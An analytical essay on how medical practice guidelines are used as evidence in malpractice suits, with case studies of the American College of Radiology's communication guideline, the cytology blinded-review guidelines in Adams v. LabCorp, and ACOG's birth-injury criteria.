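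These studies are more than thirty years old, and an average across so many subjects is a poor guide to any one of them. Still, they support Mello's view that a guideline often describes ideal practice instead of customary practice.

A simple calculation shows what such figures imply. Let c be the share of physicians who follow a guideline and n the share whose care is unacceptable. If everyone who follows the guideline gives acceptable care, all the unacceptable care is among those who depart from it:

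share of departures that are unacceptable = n / (1 − c)

Suppose that one physician in ten gives unacceptable care. At 54.5 percent compliance, only 22 percent of departures are unacceptable, so a departure is weak evidence of negligence. At 88 percent compliance, the estimate for ordinary deliveries under the obstetric pathway, 83 percent of departures are unacceptable. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and physicians whose patients were injured and sued are not a random sample, but neither changes the conclusion that a departure is stronger evidence when compliance is higher. Hall's argument is strong for guidelines that about half of physicians follow and weak for guidelines like the anesthesiologists' monitoring standards, which most anesthesiologists already met. Section 6(b) treats both kinds of guideline the same way, and the patient needs an expert in either case.

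The Restatement's definition of proper care also changes what low compliance with a guideline means. Under a custom test, a guideline that half the profession ignores isn't the standard. Under section 5, the court asks what physicians regard as competent, so the reason for ignoring the guideline matters. Mello notes that physicians may not know about the guideline, may disagree with it, may think it does not fit the patient, or may lack the equipment to follow it. Disagreement is good evidence that peers accept other ways of practicing, but ignorance is not.

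### Both sides or neither

Mello instead argued from the same low compliance that patients should not be able to use guidelines to prove negligence, because a physician who practices as most colleagues do should not lose a lawsuit for falling short of an ideal. Physicians would also have had little notice of the higher standard, and they might order still more unnecessary tests because they could not tell which of several vague or conflicting guidelines a court would apply.

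Mello opposed letting plaintiffs use guidelines against physicians, but she also opposed letting only physicians use them. American evidence law usually admits relevant evidence for both sides, and the exceptions have specific reasons. For example, prosecutors generally may not open with evidence of a defendant's bad character, because jurors might convict for past conduct. Mello found no comparable reason to favor physicians. She doubted that they needed protection from lawsuits more than other defendants did, and thought that legislatures could limit liability more directly if they wanted to. She also did not think guidelines would end disputes between hired experts. She concluded that guidelines should be available to both sides or to neither, and preferred neither.

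Her argument about evidence applies fully to laws like Maine's, which kept out a patient's evidence, but only partly to section 6(b), which still lets a patient's expert cite a guideline to the jury. Hall points out that courts often give the same kind of evidence different effects depending on who has the burden of proof. The 54.5 percent figure also supports him more than her. A practice that half of physicians follow is respectable, so compliance should count for a good deal even where departure counts for little.

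Mello also objects that a health insurer's cost-saving guideline, or one based on weak evidence, could excuse negligent care, and this objection still holds. The reporters rely on judges to exclude such texts as not authoritative, but admit that "additional case-law development will be needed" to settle what qualifies. Mello's preferred rule would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to enforce because an expert can present a guideline's content as a personal opinion, as Bovbjerg and Berenson noted about Maine.

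### Whether a profession may set its own test

Hall thinks the deeper disagreement is about who decides what good care is. Stewart and Peck rely on Judge Hand's opinion in the tugboat case, where he wrote that a calling "never may set its own tests". They fear that section 6(b) would let physicians write standards to justify poor practice. Hall answers that Hand's rule does not extend to physicians, and the ALI has taken the same position on professionals generally. If professionals agree on what the standard of care requires, a jury may not second-guess them.

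Hall has the better legal argument, but a guideline panel is not the whole profession. The low compliance rates show that a panel can publish advice that many physicians don't follow. A guideline can count as the profession's own judgment only after somebody shows that physicians in the field regard care that follows it as competent.

The two sides also disagree about how much to trust the panels. Stewart and Peck cite the Connecticut attorney general's antitrust investigation of a Lyme disease guideline, after which the Infectious Diseases Society of America agreed in 2008 to reassess the guideline under an independent arbiter. They also claim that the profession considers up to half of guidelines untrustworthy. Hall traces this figure to a Spanish article and notes that it reflects the views of researchers, not practicing physicians. He is right that they misdescribed it, but if researchers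 found so many guidelines untrustworthy, judges still have good reason to ask how a panel worked.

Hall's stronger reply is that the alternative, expert testimony, is no better. He reprints passages from Stewart and Peck with "experts" in place of "guidelines" to show that the same complaints fit hired witnesses, who often rely on little more than personal experience. An authoritative panel consults a range of practitioners and reviews the evidence on outcomes before anyone knows who will be sued. Neither side measures whether panels or experts describe competent care more accurately, though the policy dispute depends most on that factual question. A biased guideline could also distort every suit in which judges accept it, whereas a biased expert distorts one trial.

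The reporters also hope that section 6(b) will reduce defensive medicine. When physicians order extra tests out of fear, those tests become customary, and courts that rely on custom then expect them from everyone. Guidelines that recommend restraint could break this cycle if physicians trusted courts to respect them. But the reporters' example suggests that section 6(b) would not give physicians much confidence. The reporters cite Daniel Merenstein's account of a trial in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution about a blood test for prostate cancer. Section 6(b) lets a jury accept such guidelines, but that jury was apparently already free to do so.

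### What each rule rewards in drafting

The firm-rule formula roughly shows how each rule would affect a society deciding how strictly to write its guidelines. The amounts for B (the saving from compliance) and C (the added loss from departure) are invented, and other gains are set to zero.

| Legal rule | B | C | A firm rule pays if physicians complied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides may cite it, and juries punish departures heavily | 1 | 3 | more than 75% of disputes |
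| Both sides may cite it, with equal effect | 1 | 1 | more than 50% |
| Section 6(b) | 2 | 1 | more than 33% |
| Maine's law, on paper | 3 | 0 | any share above zero |
| Neither side may cite it | 0 | 0 | no share; only other gains count |

Section 6(b) matters mainly when one side has no expert, so its real effect is probably closer to the figures in the row above. Even with the table's figures for section 6(b), a firm rule would not be worthwhile at the 25 percent compliance found in insurers' files.

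Section 6(b) gives a medical society less reason to write lenient guidelines than Maine's law did, because the judge must find the guideline authoritative and the jury can still believe the patient's expert.

The same rule also makes ambitious guidelines safer to write. When a departure cannot prove negligence by itself, a society can recommend care that half its members do not yet give, with less fear that a court will hold them to it. If courts gave guidelines equal weight as evidence for and against physicians, the society would have more reason to wait until most members complied, as the anesthesiologists did before they made pulse oximetry mandatory.

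## The American College of Radiology's communication standard, 1991 to today

The American College of Radiology, the main professional society of American radiologists, has revised one short document eight times since 1991. The document sets out when radiologists may simply send a written report on an X-ray or scan and when they must make sure that the treating physician knows the result. The college has changed the document's title from "Standard" to "Guideline" to "Practice Parameter", loosened some of the duties and tightened others. It now cautions against using the document in lawsuits.

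### How a courtesy became a duty

For most of the last century, radiologists thought their job ended with the written report. They might telephone a physician about an urgent finding, but *Breakdowns in communication of radiological findings*, by Berlin, Murphy and Singh, describes this as a courtesy that nobody required. Courts began to require it twenty years before the college wrote its standard. In 1971 a federal court in Indiana found a radiologist negligent because he dictated a report of a skull fracture on Christmas Day and did not telephone, although he could have foreseen that the holiday would delay the report. In 1979 an Ohio appeals court considered the case of a four-year-old whose physician and parents did not learn of a broken elbow for two months. It held that "direct contact with the treating physician is necessary" in certain situations.

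Screening mammography made such failures more likely. Physicians who order an X-ray because of a symptom wait for the result, but few people expect bad news from a routine screening, so a missing report may go unnoticed. In a 1985 policy on breast screening, the college told radiologists to make sure that a primary care physician had acknowledged a positive result. Its 1990 mammography standard called for communication by telephone, certified mail or another method that documented receipt.

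Plaintiffs' lawyers soon found these texts. Berlin's *To Call or Not to Call* describes a Missouri nurse whose mammogram in January 1988 showed a suspicious lesion. The hospital mailed the report to a family physician who had not ordered the test, and his staff filed it. He first noticed the report 14 months later, when she came to him with a lump. Her lawyer obtained the 1985 policy and the later standards, and the parties settled for $100,000, of which the radiologist paid $20,000. The radiologist's lawyer thought that the college's texts and an expert's testimony would have made it extremely difficult for the defense to convince a jury.

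The college's texts were weaker evidence than this settlement suggests. In 1985 it asked for a prompt written report and an acknowledgment, but not a telephone call, and it published the more detailed standards after the mammogram. A court should judge physicians by the standard in force at the time of care, but the radiologist's lawyer evidently did not want to rely on that argument before a jury.

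### What each version required

The 1991 standard covered all of diagnostic radiology. The college then revised it in 1995, 1999, 2001, 2005, 2010, 2014, 2020 and 2025. These were the main rules on contact:

| Version | Title | Main rule on contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Standard | Some circumstances "may require direct communication" of unusual, unexpected or urgent findings |
| 1995 | Standard | Radiologists communicate "significant unexpected findings" directly |
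| 1999 | Standard | If treatment is urgent and radiologists cannot reach the physician, they contact the patient |
| 2001 | Standard | Significant unexpected findings may go by a method that "reasonably ensures receipt" |
| 2005 | Guideline | Radiologists expedite nonroutine reports so as to reasonably ensure "timely receipt" |
| 2010 | Guideline | The final report is only the "definitive documentation" of the result |
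| 2020 | Practice Parameter | Nonroutine contact may be needed for findings that "may worsen over time" |
| 2025 | Practice Parameter | Electronic messages are appropriate if they "provide documentation of receipt" |

The rule became firmer in the 1990s. Schreiber (1997), in *Communicating with the referring physician*, concluded that academic radiologists met the college's recommendation on unexpected significant findings. He called that recommendation "the standard of care", though the college now says nobody should use its documents that way. According to Raskin (2004), in *Communication and malpractice*, radiologists had to communicate these findings directly until 2002, when the college loosened the rule so that a written report might be enough in most cases. Raskin, a radiologist and lawyer who advised the Florida Radiological Society, warned that a radiologist could still be sued if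 the report arrived too late.

The 2005 revision was much longer. *Radiologists' Risks in Communicating Unexpected Findings* reports that the college dropped the term "significant unexpected finding" and introduced "nonroutine communications". These covered findings that needed urgent treatment, findings that contradicted an earlier reading, and unexpected findings that could seriously harm the patient. *Failure to Communicate* (Berlin, 2007) quotes two other passages from the revision. One gave radiologists an "ethical responsibility" to ensure that patients learned of unexpected or serious findings, whoever had ordered the test. The other made referring physicians share the responsibility for obtaining the results of tests they ordered.

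Until 2010, the college treated the final report as the definitive means of telling the physician the result. Raskin explains in *Hobson's choice* that the 2010 revision made the report only the definitive record. The title refers to a choice with only one option, because he thought radiologists now had to contact the physician directly about urgent or unexpected findings. The college did not literally require this, since it still let radiologists choose the method of communication.

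The American College of Radiology's *Tabular Index* (August 2019) already lists the 2014 revision as a "Practice Parameter". The *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2020) includes findings that need no immediate attention but could worsen and harm the patient if nobody acts. Radiologists "should document all nonroutine communications" under this version.

The current *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, changed only a few words about contact, mostly in the patient's favor. The introduction now lists patients among those who must receive results in time. In the 2020 text, radiologists "may feel it is appropriate" to tell the patient directly when an employer or insurer has ordered the test. In the 2025 text, doing so "should be considered reasonable" in certain situations.

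### The task force of 2003

In the summer of 2003, after what *Diagnostic radiology reporting and communication* (Kushner and Lucey, 2005) describes as more than a decade of debate, the college appointed a task force to study malpractice claims and court decisions about radiologists' communication and recommend what to do about the existing text. The only other instruction was to keep in mind the college's motto, "Quality is our image". The task force consulted outside lawyers, reviewed claims data and surveyed the college's members. The college's council received a draft of a new guideline in May 2004 and adopted a revision the following year.

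Siegel reports in *Goodbye, Mr. Cox* that the task force recommended extensive revisions, a summit with other medical organizations, a more detailed document on managing legal risk, and more education for members. These recommendations don't suggest that the college wanted to abandon the subject. But the college had asked specifically about lawsuits, so the people who prepared the 2005 revision knew in detail how courts had treated radiologists.

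Members' main objections were about fairness and practicality. Siegel reports that many thought the legal system burdened radiologists unfairly, since the physician who orders a test could also ask for the result. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Communication failures present big legal risk* (2005), Chesbrough, a Michigan radiologist, says everyone calls about a collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest, but small lung nodules, kidney masses and patches of pneumonia are too common for radiologists to stop and call about each one.

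Kushner and Lucey answered that radiologists would be liable for communication errors "even if there had never been a guideline". Earlier court decisions support them: courts in Indiana, Washington, Ohio, New Jersey and Arkansas had all found a duty to communicate before 1991. But a guideline could still make such cases easier to win or more expensive to settle. In a Michigan case that Chesbrough describes, a radiologist reported a suspicious lung nodule, and the report went into the patient's chart without the physician seeing it. The plaintiff faulted the radiologist for not making the direct contact that the college's standards required, and the radiologist and the hospital settled for more than $2 million. The radiologist might have lost without the standard, but the standard clearly gave the plaintiff an argument.

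Raskin agreed with Kushner and Lucey, arguing in 2010 that liability came from court decisions and that the guideline only gave radiologists the tools to reduce their risk. Berlin thought the guideline itself mattered more in court. He cited the college's own lawyer, who had warned that plaintiffs would use the standards as a "weapon", and in 2006 he said in AuntMinnie's *radiology communication is more than the report* that more lawyers than radiologists probably knew the guideline. Like Raskin, he still advised radiologists to contact the physician and document the contact.

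Lucey and Kushner (2010) reviewed the document again before the 2010 vote, in *The ACR Guideline on Communication*. They called the document one of the college's most controversial guidelines but judged its role "overall beneficial". Their assessment was not independent, because Lucey worked in the college's quality and safety department.

### How many lawsuits there were

Berlin and colleagues report that communication was an issue in only 1.5 percent of Chicago-area lawsuits over diagnostic radiology between 1975 and 1995. In New York State, communication failures contributed to more than 15 percent of radiology lawsuits in 1990. The New York suits predate the 1991 standard, so it can't have caused them, although the college's mammography texts may have contributed to some.

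The task force's survey found that about a quarter of respondents had faced at least one lawsuit over failed communication. Berlin's 2007 article reports this as 25 percent of all radiologists from 1999 through 2003, but also reports nine such lawsuits a year nationally, with an average payment of $1.9 million. The 25 percent and the nine lawsuits a year can't both be right, because even if there were only 20,000 radiologists, a quarter of them would be 5,000 people in five years, or 1,000 a year.

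The figure of nine cases a year probably comes from a much smaller source. Siegel reports that the task force reviewed a publication on verdicts and settlements and found 46 communication cases, close to the 45 that nine a year would produce over five years. Radiologists were responsible in 25 of the 46, usually together with other physicians, and the average settlement was $1.9 million. Such publications tend to report large cases, so the typical payment was probably lower. The 25 percent figure may also cover radiologists' whole careers, as in the college's 2013 survey.

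That later survey received 3,400 responses. Berlin and colleagues report that 23 percent of radiologists had faced a communication lawsuit, 49 percent had not, and 28 percent did not answer the question. Among those who answered the question, 32 percent had been sued. The true share could be lower or higher than the earlier 25 percent, so the surveys don't show whether these lawsuits became more common.

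Berlin later wrote that these lawsuits were increasing steadily, but he acknowledged in the same editorial that no accurate data existed after 2013, according to Radiology Business' *‘A guilty conscience may linger forever’*. He relied partly on a survey in which 60 percent of primary care residents thought radiologists should call them about significant abnormal findings, while half of radiology residents considered that much contact excessive. Such disagreement could lead to lawsuits, but it doesn't show whether they were increasing.

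According to a trade report, *MIR 2014 Calling in Critical Findings*, plaintiffs won or settled 59 percent of the cases in the 2013 survey, and another 29 percent ended in a dismissal or a win for the radiologist. These suits are hard to defend because the radiologist's own report shows that he or she saw the abnormality.

The same trade report cites a 1997 study of malpractice suits against radiologists. In nearly 60 percent of the suits, nobody had directly contacted the referring physician. The study is of limited use because it doesn't include how often radiologists made direct contact in similar cases that never led to a suit.

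Berlin thought a firm rule could end such suits, and gave mammography as his example. Since 1999, federal law has required facilities to send every patient a plain-language summary of her results within 30 days. In *Failure of radiologic communication*, Berlin (2010) says that suits over uncommunicated mammograms then virtually disappeared, though he gives no counts. According to Siegel, the Physician Insurers Association of America, a group of malpractice insurers, found communication problems in 28 percent of breast cancer claims filed from 1995 to 2002. The figure does not refute Berlin, because that period includes four years before the law took effect and claims often arrive years after the care, but it does mean that the improvement needs better evidence than his impression.

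### The disclaimer and the courts

The college has always put a disclaimer on its standards, but the early one was milder. In the early 1990s every page carried a statement that the standards "are not rules but attempts to define principles of practice". The college added that it was "prudent to document the rationale for any deviation". A plaintiff could use that advice against a radiologist who had departed from the standard without recording why.

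The current preamble is much more explicit. The college describes its documents as educational tools that are "not intended, nor should they be used, to establish a legal standard of care". It cautions against using them in litigation over a practitioner's decisions and says that departing from them, "standing alone", does not necessarily fall below the standard of care. Physicians who depart substantially from the text "may consider documenting" their reasons, which is weaker than the old advice.

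The college's texts included the denial of a legal role by 2008 at the latest, since a 2013 court decision relied on it in a document revised in 2008. The preamble now has a footnote about that decision, so its present form dates from 2013 or later. The college left the wording unchanged between the 2020 and 2025 versions.

Courts have not treated the disclaimer consistently. In 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to read a college standard as a national rule on who may perform fluoroscopy (live X-ray imaging), partly because the college had said that its standards were not meant to set a legal standard of care. That case was a dispute between medical societies and the state nursing board, not a malpractice suit. In *Stanley v. McCarver*, an Arizona case about a radiologist who had not told a patient about her abnormal chest X-ray, judges found that a specialty society's published standards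 were "useful in determining the duty" even if those standards did not set the standard of care. Berlin attributes this passage to the state's Supreme Court in 2004, while the college, in a footnote, attributes it to a 2003 concurring opinion in the appeals court.

The sentence about shared responsibility did not protect radiologists much either. In *Williams v. Le* (2008), a Virginia radiologist found a blood clot in a woman's leg, could not reach her physician by telephone, and had the report faxed. The physician did not read it in time, and the woman died. A jury found for the radiologist, but the Virginia Supreme Court reversed. Berlin and colleagues say the court found the radiologist's failure to make direct contact sufficient for liability. In the passages Berlin quoted in 2010, however, the court decided only that the physician's failure to read the fax did not by itself free the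 radiologist from responsibility. Those passages don't show that the law required a telephone call, but a radiologist clearly could not escape liability just by pointing out that the other physician shared the duty.

The American College of Radiology sometimes treats the document as binding. Under its accreditation rules for imaging facilities, reporting procedures "must be in compliance" with the communication guideline. A plaintiff's lawyer could fairly ask why a guideline that facilities must follow to be accredited should be treated as only educational in court.

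### Did the college soften its rules?

The title and the preamble clearly became softer. They matter for how a lawyer can use the document, but neither changes what radiologists have to do. (The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) still has the older title.)

The college has relaxed its rules on how radiologists deliver findings. They once had to communicate significant unexpected findings directly, but can now use electronic messages if they have proof of receipt. However, they have to do more to make sure the message arrives. A mailed report was often enough under the 1991 text, but since 2010 it has not been enough for urgent or unexpected findings. Radiologists also have more to document and more reason to contact patients. Overall, the document is more demanding than it was in 1991, though for significant findings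 that are not urgent it is probably less demanding than it was in the late 1990s.

People who followed the standard closely disagreed about whether it had become looser or stricter. Raskin wrote in 2004 that the college had loosened the rule on significant unexpected findings. A year later, Chesbrough wrote that the college had strengthened it by requiring direct contact. In a 2010 interview with Yee, in *Leaders in Imaging*, Berlin described the rule as requiring a manner that "ensures receipt". He left out "reasonably", a qualification the college had added to protect its members, which does them little good if the experts who advise them omit it.

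The college's reasons are only partly on record. It said openly that it did not want its documents used in litigation, so the preamble clearly had a legal motive. It also asked the 2003 task force to study lawsuits. Raskin wrote that the 2010 change was meant to reflect reality and recent court decisions, so in that case legal pressure made the text stricter.

The college's motive for changing the title can only be inferred. It probably wasn't responding only to communication lawsuits, because Berlin wrote in 2007 that its whole series of guidelines had previously been called standards. The date is also uncertain. Raskin later placed the change in the 2005 revision, but he was already calling the document a "Practice Guideline" in April 2004. *Practice guidelines* (2004), an article on the college's experience, mentions members' fear of greater liability and says that physicians welcomed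 steps they thought would reduce the risks of guidelines. A less demanding title could have been one of those steps, but the date and the article are not enough to prove it.

Berlin also believed that the drafters chose the words "reasonably ensures timely receipt" carefully, to give local radiologists wide latitude. He did not say whether they wanted it for legal or practical reasons. The practical reasons were strong. In the 2013 survey, 97 percent of radiologists agreed that they should report emergency findings in person or by telephone, but only 24 percent said the same of significant unexpected findings. The firm-rule formula predicts that a society will be strict about emergency findings and flexible about significant unexpected ones, which is roughly what the college did. But a society that followed its members' custom would do the same, and the guideline may have influenced the answers,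 since the survey came twelve years after the 2001 revision.

The latitude also has a disadvantage for radiologists. Because the college did not define "reasonably ensures", a radiologist who sends a fax or an email may still have to persuade a jury that it was enough. Berlin advised that a fax or an email would be enough only if the radiologist had a definite indication that someone had received and read it. A rule that named acceptable methods would have protected every radiologist who used one, as Hall argued about precise guidelines in general.

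The formula can also explain why the college tightened the rule in 2010. If Kushner and Lucey were right that courts would hold radiologists liable with or without a guideline, a stricter text added little to C, the loss when a plaintiff cites it, and it warned members about a duty many did not know they had. Berlin estimated that fewer than 10 percent of radiologists around 2000 would have said that appeals courts required direct communication. At a mock malpractice trial during a 2009 meeting, 92 percent of those who answered a questionnaire said so. Berlin's figure was only a guess, and those who attended the trial were probably better informed than most radiologists. But members were already losing such cases, so the college had good reason to tell them plainly what courts expected.

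## Obstetric and cytology guidelines written with lawsuits in mind

A medical society that fears lawsuits can soften the rules for its own members, and it can also write down what a patient should have to prove before a court finds a physician negligent. Physicians cannot break that second kind of rule, so plaintiffs have no violation of it to cite. In the firm-rule formula, C is zero and the society gains B in every dispute, even when the physician's care was poor. The main limit is that judges may not accept the text. Defendants have used texts by two pathology societies and by the obstetricians' national college in this way.

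### Blinded review of Pap smears

The facts of the pathology case come from *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia. Christina Adams had five Pap smears between January 2006 and September 2008. Cytotechnologists, who are trained to recognize abnormal cells but are not physicians, examined the slides for LabCorp. In August 2009 Adams learned that she had cervical cancer that had already spread to her lymph nodes.

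Adams's expert was Dorothy Rosenthal, a Johns Hopkins pathologist who had trained cytotechnologists for over forty years. Rosenthal spent about 90 minutes with the slides and concluded that LabCorp's staff had missed cells they should have flagged. She knew that Adams had cancer and looked at no other patient's slides.

LabCorp asked the trial judge to exclude Rosenthal's opinion, citing guidelines from the College of American Pathologists and the American Society of Cytopathology. Both guidelines, according to their titles, cover the review of slides "in the context of litigation or potential litigation". Under them, a plaintiff was supposed to have her slides mixed with normal and abnormal ones from other patients and sent to several reviewers who did not know which were hers. There could be no breach unless the reviewers consistently found that the laboratory had missed significant abnormalities.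 The judge excluded the opinion, and without it Adams lost before trial.

The societies had a scientific reason for blinding. Paxton (2015), in the pathologists' own magazine, reports that reviewers who know a patient later developed cancer search her old slides intensively. Barbara Crothers, who chaired the pathologists' cytopathology committee, said such reviews can find something atypical in 50 to 90 percent of cases. If so, finding an atypical cell in such a review is weak evidence that a careful worker would have noticed it in a routine screening of ten minutes or less.

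Requiring several reviewers to agree is a separate matter. Suppose that a share r of competent reviewers would flag a given slide, and that k reviewers must all flag it. The chance that the plaintiff passes is

r^k

If nine in ten competent people would flag a slide, all three reviewers on a panel would flag it only 73 percent of the time, but at least two would flag it 97 percent of the time. The guidelines used the word "consistent", which a defendant could read as unanimous. Blinding the reviewers removes a bias, but requiring unanimity would also protect some laboratories that missed what almost everyone else would have seen.

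### Why the appeals court refused the guidelines

The appeals court reversed the trial judge and sent the case back. It held that the judge had made an error of law by relying on the guidelines, because federal evidence rules do not let courts "delegate to potential defendants" decisions about their own liability. The court called the guidelines "policy proposals" to limit how judges could find the societies' members negligent. Laboratories did not use them to screen for cancer.

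Federal judges may ask whether a method is generally accepted among scientists. The Eleventh Circuit held that this means acceptance in the field's ordinary work, outside litigation. A profession's opinion about what plaintiffs should have to prove doesn't count as general acceptance.

The rules were also one-sided, which counted against them. Only someone "asserting a violation of the standard of care" had to use blinded reviewers, and LabCorp's own expert had not used them. One guideline urged the parties to consider mediation or non-binding arbitration before going to court, which the judges took as a sign that the societies wanted fewer lawsuits. The judges accepted that Rosenthal might have been biased, but thought LabCorp could bring this out in cross-examination and that jurors understand hindsight. One of the three judges wrote separately about how to assess expert testimony but agreed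 with the rest of the reasoning, including on the guidelines.

The ruling is narrower than some of its language suggests. Hall reads it as rejecting one untrustworthy set of guidelines, not the use of guidelines in defense generally. Similarly, defense lawyers in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Woodbury and Hobbs Discuss Use of Litigation Guidelines* (2014) attributed the problem to guidelines that purport to govern the admissibility of evidence instead of recommending treatment. Both readings fit the opinion. The court did not rule on whether LabCorp had been negligent, and it did not say that blinded review was a bad method.

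Jack Bierig, a lawyer who helped write the guidelines, told Paxton that the societies had acted in good faith. He compared blinded review to a police lineup, in which a witness must pick the suspect out of a group. He also thought the guidelines were no different from an amicus brief, in which an outside group gives a court its opinion. But judges know that a brief is advocacy, whereas LabCorp had offered the guidelines as evidence of what the profession requires.

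Bierig nevertheless advised the pathologists to apply the same method to both sides' experts and to explain their reasons. In December 2014 their committee recommended only minor edits. Schachtman Law's *The Eleventh Circuit Confuses Adversarial and Methodological Bias, Manifestly Erroneously* says the societies wanted both to protect members from exaggerated claims and to make a valid scientific point. That seems right, and it helps explain why the committee found little to change in a document the judges considered partisan.

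The guidelines may have reduced lawsuits before the ruling. Claims had risen after 1992 federal regulations led laboratories to recheck old slides from patients newly found to have serious abnormalities. After a Rhode Island hospital had to recheck a series of slides and issue corrected reports, patients filed 15 lawsuits, and some of those patients did not have cancer. The pathologists held a conference on liability in 1996, and the two societies developed the guidelines in 1998. The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, averaged 19.7 Pap smear claims a year from 1995 to 1997, about seven a year from 1998 to 2003, and 1.4 a year from 2004 to 2010.

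Guidelines about evidence could work faster than guidelines about care, because lawyers can apply them at once to the cases of patients who are already injured. But the years before 1998 were probably unusually bad, and laboratories were also adopting automated screening and better ways to prepare slides. Crothers cited those improvements as the main reasons litigation had changed.

### The criteria for brain injury at birth

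The Eleventh Circuit knew of no earlier case in which an industry group had tried to define the evidence courts should accept against its members, but obstetricians had arguably done something close to it. Parents of children with cerebral palsy, a lasting movement disorder, often claim that the child's brain lacked oxygen during labor and that a timely cesarean would have prevented the injury. In 1992, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) issued a bulletin listing signs that had to be present before anyone could attribute the injury to labor.

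*Neurologic Birth Injury* (2010), an article by plaintiffs' lawyers in a legal medicine journal, lists the four signs in a newborn: acid in the blood, a persistently low Apgar score (a quick rating of the baby's condition), neurological symptoms and damage to several organs. The bulletin stated that "all of the following criteria must be present".

The lawyers object that a sign can be common in an injury without being present in every case. A serious car crash usually requires a tow truck, but passengers can be hurt even when the car can still be driven. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that labor caused the injury in 20 of every 100 children whose parents sue. Each sign appears in 90 percent of the children injured by labor and in 30 percent of the others, independently of the other signs.

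| Signs present | Children injured in labor | Other children | Chance that labor caused the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 13.1 | 0.6 | 95% |
| Three | 5.8 | 6.0 | 49% |
| Two | 1.0 | 21.2 | 4% |

In a civil suit the plaintiff must show only that a claim is more likely true than not. For a child with three signs, the chance that labor caused the injury is close to 50 percent, yet the bulletin would have ruled the claim out. If labor caused 30 percent of the injuries instead of 20, that chance would rise to 62 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real signs tend to occur together, but they show that the result depends on how often labor causes cerebral palsy, which the two sides dispute.

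In *First of America Bank v. United States* (1990), a federal judge in Michigan had written that holding plaintiffs to such criteria would make their proof "essentially conclusive". The law firm Miller & Zois says in *ACOG Guidelines and Birth Injury Malpractice Lawsuits* that the criteria in that case came from the college's bulletin, but the bulletin appeared later. *Neurologic Birth Injury* more plausibly connects the case with earlier criteria associated with Karin Nelson, a researcher on cerebral palsy.

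In 2003 the college and the American Academy of Pediatrics published a longer report with a new list of four essential criteria for linking cerebral palsy to a lack of oxygen during labor: acid in the blood at birth, encephalopathy (disturbed brain function) in the newborn, one of two types of cerebral palsy, and no other identifiable cause. A low Apgar score and organ damage, which were essential in 1992, were now only suggestive. The plaintiffs' lawyers complain that the college never explained the change.

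### Was the 2003 report written for the courtroom?

Plaintiffs' lawyers say the report was written to defend lawsuits. One of them claims on the blog Litigation & Trial that its "sole purpose" was to keep injured children from getting compensation. The main evidence is a 2004 deposition of Franklin Miller, a former president of the college. According to the law firm Miller & Zois, a lawyer asked him whether the stated reason for developing the report was to defend lawsuits. He answered that obstetricians were often sued over things they could not control, and that this was "one of the things I wanted to address". The firm advises other lawyers to check the transcript before quoting it.

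If the quotation is accurate, lawsuits were one reason for the report, but not necessarily the only one, and the criteria could still be right. In 2003 a newspaper quoted Nelson, who served on both of the college's committees, as going further and saying that the criteria were "intended for litigation", because juries don't understand the limits of current technology. This remark also comes through the lawyers on the other side, and a scientist who thought juries were getting the science wrong could have said it in good faith.

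The most damaging testimony, about how the criteria were used, came from Gary Hankins, who chaired both committees. In 2007 he testified for an obstetrician in Florida, where a no-fault plan compensates some birth injuries, so a physician can benefit from showing that the injury did happen during labor. According to *Neurologic Birth Injury*, Hankins swore that the criteria were not essential and that each case must be judged on its own merits. He said a baby could recover from acidosis before delivery, and an examiner might miss the encephalopathy. If those explanations are sound, they apply equally when parents sue.

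The blog also gives a reason to doubt that the college designed the list for its members. It says that an international task force had already published most of the criteria in 1999, though that task force may have been too strict, as the blog argues.

The college argued its own case on medical grounds, writing in the report's preface that the causes of cerebral palsy were complex and incompletely understood, which made prevention difficult. *Should the 30-minute rule for emergent cesarean delivery be applied universally?* (Chauhan and Mendez-Figueroa, 2015) cites research in which fewer than 1 percent of labors with certain abnormal heart-rate patterns led to cerebral palsy. That figure explains the worry about juries, which can easily overestimate the connection when they see an abnormal tracing and a disabled child.

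But the college also disciplined members over their testimony. A member could file a complaint accusing another of "egregious" testimony, and physicians chosen by the college decided it. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the process could only hurt patients, since a plaintiff who was not a member could not complain about a defense expert. If experts feared being disciplined, the criteria could have influenced cases that no judge ever ruled on.

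In 2014 the college and the pediatricians replaced the essential criteria with a broader assessment that includes heart-rate patterns, brain imaging, the placenta and the mother's condition. Miller & Zois report that the new edition warns against treating it as a set of rigid rules. Defense experts can therefore no longer fairly present the old list as the college's current view. The revision should also matter in suits over earlier births. Courts judge a physician's care by the standards of the time, but what caused an injury is a question of fact, and the newest science is relevant to answering it.

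The obstetric criteria lasted longer in court than the cytology guidelines probably could have, because they were part of a scientific report on disease that defense experts could cite as medical literature. The pathologists had put litigation in the title of their guidelines. Judges who look only for open attempts to set rules of evidence would miss a text that has much the same effect but is presented as medical science.

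### The 30-minute sentence

Plaintiffs also made heavy use of a sentence by the same college, which gave the consensus that hospitals "should have the capability" to start a cesarean within 30 minutes of a physician's decision to operate. *There is no gold standard for decision-to-incision time* (OBG Management, 2007), by the obstetricians Arnold Cohen and David Jaspan, quotes it from the 2002 edition of the college's perinatal guidelines. Just before that sentence, the college wrote that no data linked the timing to the outcome and that there probably never would be any. The college's 1989 book of hospital standards had already called for the same capability.

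Cohen and Jaspan describe a case in which the obstetrician was at home and the anesthesiologist was outside the hospital when a baby's heart rate fell. The team made the incision 34 minutes after the decision to operate, and the baby was born two minutes later with severe brain damage. The parents claimed 30 minutes was the standard of care. The case settled for several million dollars, and Cohen and Jaspan consider the extra four minutes a major factor.

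The plaintiff had changed the meaning of the sentence in two ways. The sentence concerned what a hospital should be able to do, not how long each operation should take, and it described a consensus that the college admitted had no data behind it. These qualifications gave the defendants little protection because a jury can easily compare 34 minutes with 30.

Physicians often miss the 30-minute limit. Cohen and Jaspan summarize a study of 2,808 emergency cesareans at university hospitals, in which staff began 65 percent of the operations in time. Chauhan and Mendez-Figueroa cite a 2014 review of more than 30 studies in which only 36 percent of cases with an intermediate heart-rate pattern met the limit. *The Majority of Urgent Cesarean Sections* (2023), a study of 186 operations at one academic hospital, found that most missed it.

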